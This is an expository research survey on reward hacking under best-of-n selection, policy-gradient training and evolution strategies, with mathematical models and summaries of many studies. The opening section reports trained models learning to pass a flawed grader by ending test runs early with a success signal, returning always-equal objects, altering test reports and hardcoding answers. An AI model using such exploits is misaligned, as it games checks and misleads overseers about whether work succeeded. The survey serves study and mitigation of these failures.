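*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* comes closest to a direct test with reward hacking. Researchers at Meta and Duke University trained four openly available models with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The grader loaded files that the model submitted, a known weakness that let a submission interfere with its own tests. The researchers looked for three types of exploit, in which a submission ended the test run early with a success signal, returned an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or altered the test report. They counted a submission only if it contained one of these exploits, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one not used in training.

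Before the reinforcement learning, all four models were trained on the same set of about 47,000 invented documents, which discussed such exploits and described them as misbehaviour. The training settings were also the same. All four models learned to cheat, but not all in the same way. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test run early, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test report. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began using early exits later and used them less often. Both Qwen models also wrote known test answers into their programs, an exploit that was not one of the three and that also got past the stricter grader.

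These four models had the same preparation, unlike the two in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment, so the difference presumably comes from the models themselves or from chance variation between runs. Model family was a poor predictor of which exploit a model favoured, since the two Qwen models favoured different exploits while Gemma and Llama favoured the same one.

In a second set of runs, the researchers skipped the documents and described all three exploits in the prompt. All four models then mainly used the same exploit, ending the test run early, under five versions of the prompt that ranged from a request to cheat to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. A shared hint may make a varied population behave much more like a single optimizer. However, the prompted runs also started from the models' publicly released, instruction-tuned versions and had no KL penalty.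 The runs with documents had a small one, which may have helped preserve differences between the starting models.

Four models from three families are enough to show that the same scorer and training method can lead to different exploits, but too few to estimate how often that happens or how many exploits forty models would find. It would also take several runs of each model to separate lasting preferences from chance. Gemma and the larger Qwen, the two models whose habits differed most clearly, later served as sources in the paper's experiments on how exploits pass between agents.

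### How varied today's language models are

A mix of different companies' models adds coverage only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

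Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this trend has continued, a population of today's best models may be less varied than one of weaker models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) is consistent with that. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That last figure is the better guide to discovery, because a search needs only one model to succeed. At least one other model correctly answered about five-sixths of the questions the best model missed. Some of those answers must have been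 lucky guesses, but models can evidently share most of their errors and still together answer more questions than any one of them alone.

How much does choosing a different model family help? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether statements were true. If two models accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

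$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates varied widely and mattered about as much as the correlation.

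The same formula can roughly estimate how much different families might add to a search for exploits. Suppose two searchers each have a 40% chance of finding a particular exploit. If their successes were independent, at least one would find it 64% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 55%, and at 0.26 it is 58%. If exploits were correlated as these errors are, replacing one of two related models with an unrelated one would help only a little.

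When the scorer is itself a language model, it can also share errors with the models it scores. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. An optimizer that shares such a mistake with its scorer earns undeserved reward from the first step, without having to search for an exploit. In a population of similar models, every member would already produce the same exploit often at the start.

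However, these studies mostly record each model's preferred answer, while finding a rare exploit depends on what a model writes once in thousands of attempts. In the toy example, the ten models prone to C differ from the other ninety in about one answer in 10,000. All hundred would look practically identical on a multiple-choice test, yet those ten raise the chance of finding C from 0.5% to 40%. High error correlations are therefore a good reason to expect different models to share common exploits, but a much weaker one for rare exploits.

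## What keeping the best of many does to the score and to true value

Finding an exploit does no harm until somebody uses the result. A best-of-n search or a set of restarts keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score, and that candidate is usually worse than its score suggests. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

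### True value plus error

Write a candidate's proxy score U as its true value V plus the scorer's error X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.58. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

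$$E[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Since the two variances are equal, half of the winner's score is true value and half is error, about 2.29 each. Despite this error, the winner is still better than roughly 99% of the candidates.

A worse scorer shrinks this gain without reversing it. If errors were spread three times as widely as true values, the winner would score about 10.2 and have a true value of about 1. More candidates still help, and with equal variances the winner's true value averages 1.77 for 100 candidates and 2.29 for 1,000. If all errors were like this, the best of a larger population would often be worth less than its score, but choosing it would not lower true value on average.

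### When a few errors are enormous

Selecting for high scores can fail to improve true value if the scorer occasionally makes a huge mistake. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, candidates selected for ever higher scores end up no better on average than candidates picked at random.

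For example, if true value is still normal but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², the largest error among 1,000 candidates is typically about 38, while the best true value is only about 3.2. The candidate with the largest error therefore nearly always wins, whatever its quality. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score rises sharply, but by my calculation its average true value falls from about 0.3 for 100 candidates to 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000.

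A KL penalty may not prevent this in a trained policy. Under the same error distribution, a policy could raise the share of answers with an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. Its average score would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the base model would be only about 0.01 nats. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

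Tests of two openly available reward models found little sign of heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. A targeted search found token sequences with higher scores, but the chatbot was so unlikely to write them that a policy would have had to move very far from it for a very small gain in score. Test suites have a different safeguard, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100% and its error is therefore limited.

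Limited errors can still do harm if they favour bad answers. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the error is independent of quality, so the winner's true value falls back to the average but no lower. The winner can be worse than a random candidate only if the scorer overrates answers that are worse than average, as it does with exploits.

### Best-of-n in the toy example

In the toy example from the opening section, best-of-n gives these results:

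| Draws | Honest work | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C | Average true value | KL from base (nats) | Upper limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.2% | 62.8% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0.68 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.46 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 36.7% | 63.2% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 10,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 36.8% | 63.2% | −0.60 | 12.9 | 15.1 |

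Taking the best of 1,000 draws gives almost the same mixture as the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and both had an average true value of 0.46. The two methods can therefore do similar damage, although best-of-n never changes the model.

The last column is the limit log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers long used this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer rates 1 higher. Even if best-of-n returns 1 every time, its divergence from the base model is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n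 draws, as with long texts.

Best-of-n can also raise any answer's probability at most n-fold, because the answer must first appear among the draws. With 1,000 draws, exploit C's probability rises from one in ten million to at most one in 10,000.

Policy-gradient training has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so small changes compound. Suppose a policy learns to always write one particular 200-token answer, and the base model gave each token a 10% chance. The policy is then about 460 nats from the base model, a distance best-of-n could not match with any realistic number of draws.

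### Keeping the best of many trained policies

Developers can combine the two methods by training many policies and keeping the one with the highest average score. Suppose that 95% of training runs in the toy example settle on exploit A and 5% on exploit B. A single run has an average true value of 0.48. Among 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one settles on B, and developers will then keep a B policy because B scores higher. The average true value of the kept policy therefore falls to 0.24. Scoring each policy on many answers doesn't prevent this, because it averages out random variation between answers but not the scorer's error about B.

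Runs that start from the same model and use the same data may also end up with similar scores, which leaves selection less to work with. Suppose the scores of 1,000 runs are normal and any two have a correlation of 0.9. Each score, measured in standard deviations, is then

$$U_i = \sqrt{0.9}\,S + \sqrt{0.1}\,E_i$$

where S is the part that all runs share and E_i is particular to run i. The shared part cannot help one run beat another. The winner's expected lead over the average run is therefore √0.1 × 3.24, or 1.025 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for independent runs. The best of only four independent runs would have about the same lead.

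A smaller lead doesn't mean the winner is safer. If the runs were equally good and differed only in how far they exploited the scorer, the winner's entire lead would be error. If they had all learned the same exploit, selecting among them could not remove it, however many runs there were.

### What Gao and colleagues measured

Much of the later work on this subject follows the design of a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n or a policy gradient method called PPO, and tracked the gold score as the true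 value.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants differ between methods and scorers. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the score peaked at 1,000 draws, it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion. That figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests why best-of-n against a learned reward model may waste effort long before it makes answers worse than the base model's. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

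With normal, independent errors, true value keeps rising with the score, so such errors cannot explain a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy's less reliable scores on answers unlike those it was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more reliable under optimization.

One of the experiment's questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for individual questions are noisy, though, and the best of 30,000, a passage about potholes, had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

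Both the rise and the later fall in gold score took far more KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. So a high proxy score from one trained policy was not clearly more misleading than the same score from the best of many draws. This result covers only repeated draws from a single model, and only scorers that were small by today's standards. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

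Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) confirm the difference in KL in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They calculated the highest reward any method could achieve for a given KL. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, so some of the trained policies' KL added no reward.

### When more draws start to hurt

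Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns as the number of draws grows. True value can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They link the pattern to how true value changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the score range. With a very large number of draws, the top end determines the effect, so if the highest-scoring answers get worse as their scores rise, more draws eventually lower true value.

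A proxy can rank nearly all answers correctly and still mislead when only the highest-scoring of many is kept. In one experiment, the proxy ranked 95% of 60,000 answers correctly but reversed the order of the top 5%. The highest-scoring of 50 draws falls in that top 5% about 92% of the time. From roughly 50 draws on, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true value than always keeping the highest-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n picks at random among the candidates but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. Choosing how strongly to favor high scores requires some measurements of true value.

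Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true value changes direction at most once as n grows, but this cannot hold for every scorer. Suppose 90% of answers are mediocre, with a true value of 0.5, and nearly 10% are good, with a true value of 1. One in 1,000 is a worthless exploit, and one in a million is brilliant and also worth 1. The scorer gives each kind a higher score than the one before. The average true value then rises to about 0.95 for the best of 30, falls to 0.01 for the best of 10,000 and rises again to 1 for the best of 10 million. A population that does badly at one size may therefore do well at a much larger one, although few developers could afford to generate that many answers.

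Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study regret, which is how far the selected answer's expected true value falls short of the best possible. With unlimited draws, their bound for best-of-n becomes

$$\text{regret} \le e_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\text{proxy}}}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\text{true}}}}\right)$$

Here e_max is the scorer's largest error on any answer, p_proxy is the total probability the base model gives to the answers with the highest proxy score, and p_true is the total probability it gives to the answers with the highest true value. The bound depends on e_max rather than the average error, which fits the idea that a large enough search will find the scorer's worst mistake. But the bound can be extremely loose. In the toy example it exceeds 6,000, while the actual regret cannot be more than 2.

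For soft best-of-n, a weighted average of the squared errors replaces the worst error, but choosing less greedily adds an extra term. Aminian and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With the weak model, using many draws made the results worse, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage.

### Why distance does not rank the methods

It is tempting to conclude that a policy gradient is more dangerous than best-of-n because it can move further from the base model. Wahi shows why this does not follow. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving a policy from the base model can change its average error by at most

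$$M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

The change can never exceed M anyway, so the bound is useful only below 2 nats. Best-of-n guarantees that only up to 19 draws.

The average error depends on which answers a policy favours, as well as how far it moves from the original model. In one of Wahi's examples, a model gives three worthless answers with equal probability, and the scorer overrates only the second. Moving 0.28 nats by concentrating on the first answer lowers the average error. Moving only 0.013 nats, but towards the second answer, raises it from 0.33 to 0.40.

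In another version of Wahi's five-answer example, the scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. The true value of best-of-n peaks at about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as more draws make it select the rarest answer more often. An idealized trained policy, which can redistribute probability freely under a KL penalty, peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tested. Selection ends up doing more harm here, but the order could change with a weaker penalty or fewer draws. The example therefore refutes the claim that selection always does less harm than a trained policy, but doesn't show that it generally does more.

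### Averaging several scorers

Since selection rewards errors, an obvious remedy is to use several scorers and average their scores. An exploit that fools only one of them then gains much less. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how far this can work. If each of J scorers has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

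$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

As J grows, this falls towards ρσ², not towards zero. Applied to the best of 1,000 candidates in the normal model, the formula gives:

| Scorers averaged | Correlation of errors | Winner's score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.55 | 2.96 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

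The average of five independent scorers is more accurate than the average of any number of scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A shared error does no harm if every scorer overrates all answers to a question equally, because the ranking stays the same. But if they all overrate the same particular answer, averaging doesn't remove the mistake, and a search can exploit it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' experiment. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Ensembles improved the final results of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, true value still fell eventually when they averaged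 the five scores, but it did not fall within 12,500 draws when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. With PPO, these two methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely.

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds during fine-tuning inherit many of the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of these models worked better when their members also differed in pretraining. Even then, some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors.

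Afrin and Shihab found strong overlap among language-model scorers too. In one test, four scorers were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, an error correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly, five scorers together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers did on average, and overstated the chosen answer's quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five clearly picked better answers than a plain average.

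Disagreement among scorers reveals only the errors they do not share. If all five give the same exploit a high score, their scores agree as closely as they would on excellent work. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a held-out test that does not share the error.

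## Evolution strategies and policy gradients on the same reward

Unlike best-of-n, which keeps its highest-scoring candidate, an evolution strategy uses the scores of its noisy copies to update a single model, then discards the copies. Qiu and colleagues think combining scores this way partly explains why they saw less reward hacking with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning.

### One step of the method

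In their version, each step has four parts:

1. The training program makes N copies of the model, usually 30, and adds a little random noise to every parameter. If θ stands for the model's parameters, copy n has the parameters θ + σε_n. Each entry of ε_n is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ, about 0.001, sets the size of the noise.
2. Each copy answers the training questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and the scorer gives the copy a score.
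3. The program subtracts the average of all N scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the copy's normalized score, Z_n.
4. The program moves the original model towards the copies that scored above average and away from the others:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here α is the learning rate. The next step starts from the changed model, with fresh noise.

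Suppose one copy out of 30 finds an exploit by chance, and only that copy earns a reward. Its normalized score is about 5.4. If α is half of σ, a common setting, this score moves the model about 9% of the way towards that copy. GRPO would make the rewarded answer itself more probable. An evolution strategy reinforces the exploit only if models moved slightly towards that copy also tend to use it.

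Mathematically, the two methods are close relatives. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, derive the evolution strategy from the same REINFORCE formula that underlies policy gradients. A policy gradient samples answers from one model, while an evolution strategy samples whole models from a normal distribution centred on θ. In both cases, the formula multiplies each sample's score by the gradient of its log-probability. For a sampled model θ′ = θ + σε, that gradient is

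$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\theta') = \frac{\theta' - \theta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

Averaging the score times ε/σ over all the copies gives the update in step 4, apart from the normalization and a constant factor.

The 30 copies are therefore not 30 independent optimizers. Adding copies has much the same effect as adding answers to a GRPO group, because it gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the parameters.

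Fewer copies may be enough. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han found that two copies can work with right-or-wrong rewards, at least for models that are already capable, if the program skips the normalization in step 3. With two copies, normalization turns the scores into +1 and −1 however small the difference between them, which may be why it can make training fail. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 16 copies did almost as well as 64 on school mathematics problems for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not for one with 0.5 billion.

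### How averaging can remove an exploit

Let F(θ) be the average proxy score of a model with parameters θ. Policy gradient training tries to raise F itself. Ba and colleagues write the evolution strategy's objective as

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = E\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Evolution strategies maximize the average score of models with parameters sampled around θ. An exploit that works at θ but fails a short distance away adds little to this average.

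Suppose an exploit appears in F as a bell-shaped bump of height 1, with the same width w in each of d directions. Averaging over the noise lowers its peak to

$$\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

If the bump is one third as wide as the noise, the fraction in brackets is 1/10, and the bump keeps 32% of its height in one dimension and about 0.001% in ten. A bump three times as wide as the noise keeps 95% in one dimension and 59% in ten. An honest solution that scores 0.7 on a wide bump can therefore beat an exploit that scores 1.0 on a narrow one.

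But averaging favours any wide solution, honest or not. Slightly altered copies of the model might well keep a simple exploit, such as ending every test run early, and might lose a delicate piece of honest reasoning.

The size of the effect also varies with the number of directions the exploit depends on. A bump with the same width in all four billion directions of a medium-sized language model would lose half its height even if it were 50,000 times wider than the noise. A bump that depended on only ten directions, and was three times as wide as the noise in each, would keep more than half. Without measurements of real exploits, the formula cannot predict which ones an evolution strategy will avoid. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for their view that smoothing explains why the two methods behave so differently.

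### Training for short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer questions briefly. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so any single character earned the maximum reward for "3 + 5 =". The only other training question asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Its reference answer was "No", which contradicts the premises, but only its length affected the reward.

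GRPO sampled 30 answers per question, and the evolution strategy used 30 copies. Both ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France. They rescaled the rewards so that 1 is the best possible. These are the means and standard deviations for the settings with the highest rewards:

| Method | Setting | Did any run hack? | Reward | KL from base (nats) |
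|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | yes | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | yes | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | no | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | no | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | no | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | no | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

With no KL penalty or a very weak one, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by answering with nonsense symbols. The averages in the first two rows exclude those runs. A slightly stronger penalty stopped the hacking. The evolution strategy earned similar rewards without any penalty and never hacked the reward. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

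Qiu and colleagues ran the evolution strategy only 12 times, across three noise levels, and no run hacked the reward. A method that hacked in one run out of five would still produce 12 clean runs about 7% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against frequent hacking on this task but weak evidence against occasional hacking.

The two methods also differed in how they chose words. GRPO sampled its answers at random, so a nonsense symbol with a 1% chance of appearing in an answer would turn up in about a quarter of its groups of 30. The evolution strategy's copies always chose the most probable token, so they would produce that symbol only if the noise made it the model's first choice. Qiu and colleagues suggest that randomness at every token gives reinforcement learning more chances to find an exploit. The evolution strategy may therefore have avoided the nonsense symbols because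 it never tried them rather than because averaging removed them. Running it with randomly sampled answers would help separate the two explanations.

### Evidence that exploits sit on narrow peaks

Work on policy gradients gives better support for the smoothing argument. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate "gold" reward model to supply the true value. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in proxy score among 32 small random changes to the parameters. They also periodically reset the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures distance. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank, and the sharpness and the proxy's error fell as it shrank.

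In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but the trained model still learned to fool it with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this hacking began. They then added a penalty on large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions. Test accuracy averaged 41% over three runs with this penalty, compared with 24% with a KL penalty and 21% with neither.

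These results suggest that some exploits sit on narrow peaks, and that a policy gradient can avoid them too. The protection would then come from flatness, and an evolution strategy would be only one way to get it. An evolution strategy averages over small noise, which penalizes the curvature of a peak, while Ackermann and colleagues penalize the steepness of the slope.

Their proof linking flat regions to accurate scores assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers. This assumption can fail in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer worthless. They also warn that their penalty could cause reward hacking instead of preventing it if a scorer overrated a broad region of bad answers, though they did not see this happen.

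### Drift away from the training task

Studies after the conciseness experiment disagree about whether an evolution strategy leaves most of the model unchanged. The low KL divergence in that experiment might suggest that it does.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under the evolution strategy, the puzzle score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the model's parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

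Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, without a KL penalty. On the first task, the evolution strategy moved the model's answers less than GRPO did, by 0.21 nats compared with 0.38, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues. But the evolution strategy had larger effects on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by an average of 0.62 nats under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. The evolution strategy's shift varied a lot between the three runs, with a median of 0.31. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 percentage points under the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 under GRPO. Scores on a test of instruction-following, however, rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

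Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward, so the scores cannot steer the model along them, and the noise from each step accumulates. If all d directions were like this, the expected squared distance from the starting model after T steps would be

$$E\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

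With their settings and four billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the model only 1.0 and 1.8 at the same stages of training.

Hoy and colleagues mixed the final parameters from both methods in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy on any of the four tasks. At least on tasks without reward hacking, the two methods seem to end up on the same broad plateau of accuracy, though the evolution strategy moves much further across it. This complicates the idea that they find different kinds of solution. Nobody has tried mixing a model that hacks the reward with one that does not.

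A model's parameters can move far without damaging the model. Ba and colleagues trained four models and found that the evolution strategy moved their parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on unrelated tasks. In one test, they reversed the smallest changes, 78% to 93% of the total, and accuracy on the training task remained broadly stable. This fits the random-walk explanation. Ba and colleagues attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting, because that study trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task.

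If small training sets cause side effects, the conciseness experiment should have been especially vulnerable because it used only two training questions. Its eight test questions were just as simple, so the low KL divergence is weak evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Such side effects can make a model less useful even when it hasn't exploited the reward. A developer who switched to an evolution strategy to prevent reward hacking would still need to test abilities that the training did not involve.

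### More varied answers, and perhaps more varied exploits

The 2026 studies agree more closely about variety. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and tested three models on six tasks each, before and after training. They measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts was correct. After GRPO, both figures were below the untrained model's in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy raised the average of both for all three models. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

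| | One attempt correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern for models with up to 32 billion parameters. They work at the same company laboratory as most of Qiu's team. For the larger models, they compared models they had trained themselves with models published by other groups, so the training recipes also differed. On three mathematics benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model lost 24 problems that the base model had solved and gained 84 new ones. The published reinforcement-learning model lost 106 and gained 52. In more than a quarter of its losses, that model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. They found that their own model's wrong answers varied more.

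Ba and colleagues trace the extra variety to differences between the noisy copies. If copy i solves a problem with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \;\ge\; 1 - (1-\bar p)^N$$

One answer from each of N copies is at least as likely to include a correct answer as N answers from a single policy that is equally good on average. The same is true of exploits. If one of 30 copies always uses an exploit and the others never do, one answer from each copy is certain to include it. Thirty answers from a single policy that uses the exploit one time in 30 have a 64% chance of including it.

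But the copies disappear after each step, and Ba and colleagues need further assumptions to show that the updated model keeps the advantage. Their measurements suggest that it often does for correct answers. If the same holds for exploits, a model trained with an evolution strategy might use exploits less often than a GRPO-trained one but produce more distinct kinds of exploit in a large sample. Choosing the best of many answers from such a model could then bring back exploits that its training had not rewarded. This is a guess, because neither group counted exploits.

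### The Qbert bug

An older experiment shows that an evolution strategy can find an exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained small neural networks to play eight Atari video games, with the game's own score as the reward. They compared two evolution strategies. OpenAI published the first in 2017, and Qiu and colleagues based their method on it. The second was a simpler design from the 1970s. In each step, it made 798 noisy copies of the network, let each play one game, and moved the network to a weighted average of the best 50. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each method three times on each game.

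In the game Qbert, one run of the older method found a bug. After completing the first level, the player jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms then began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, without the game moving on to the next level. This run averaged 263,242 points over 30 evaluation games, compared with 12,775 for the best run of OpenAI's method. The bug raised the score in only some of those games, and 22 of the 30 ended with low scores. The network was the same each time, but the games started differently. Chrabaszcz and colleagues conclude that even some of their best solutions were not robust to such variation, although evolution strategies tend to find networks that still work when noise is added to their parameters.

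Averaging protects less against an exploit with such a large payoff, because a peak worth a million points needs to keep only 1.3% of its value after averaging to beat a solution worth 12,775. This cannot fully explain the result, since both methods used only the ranking of the copies' scores, not their size. The smoothing argument also fits the older method less well, because that method moves towards its best copies instead of maximizing the average over the whole cloud. With one success in three runs, the difference between the two methods could also be luck.

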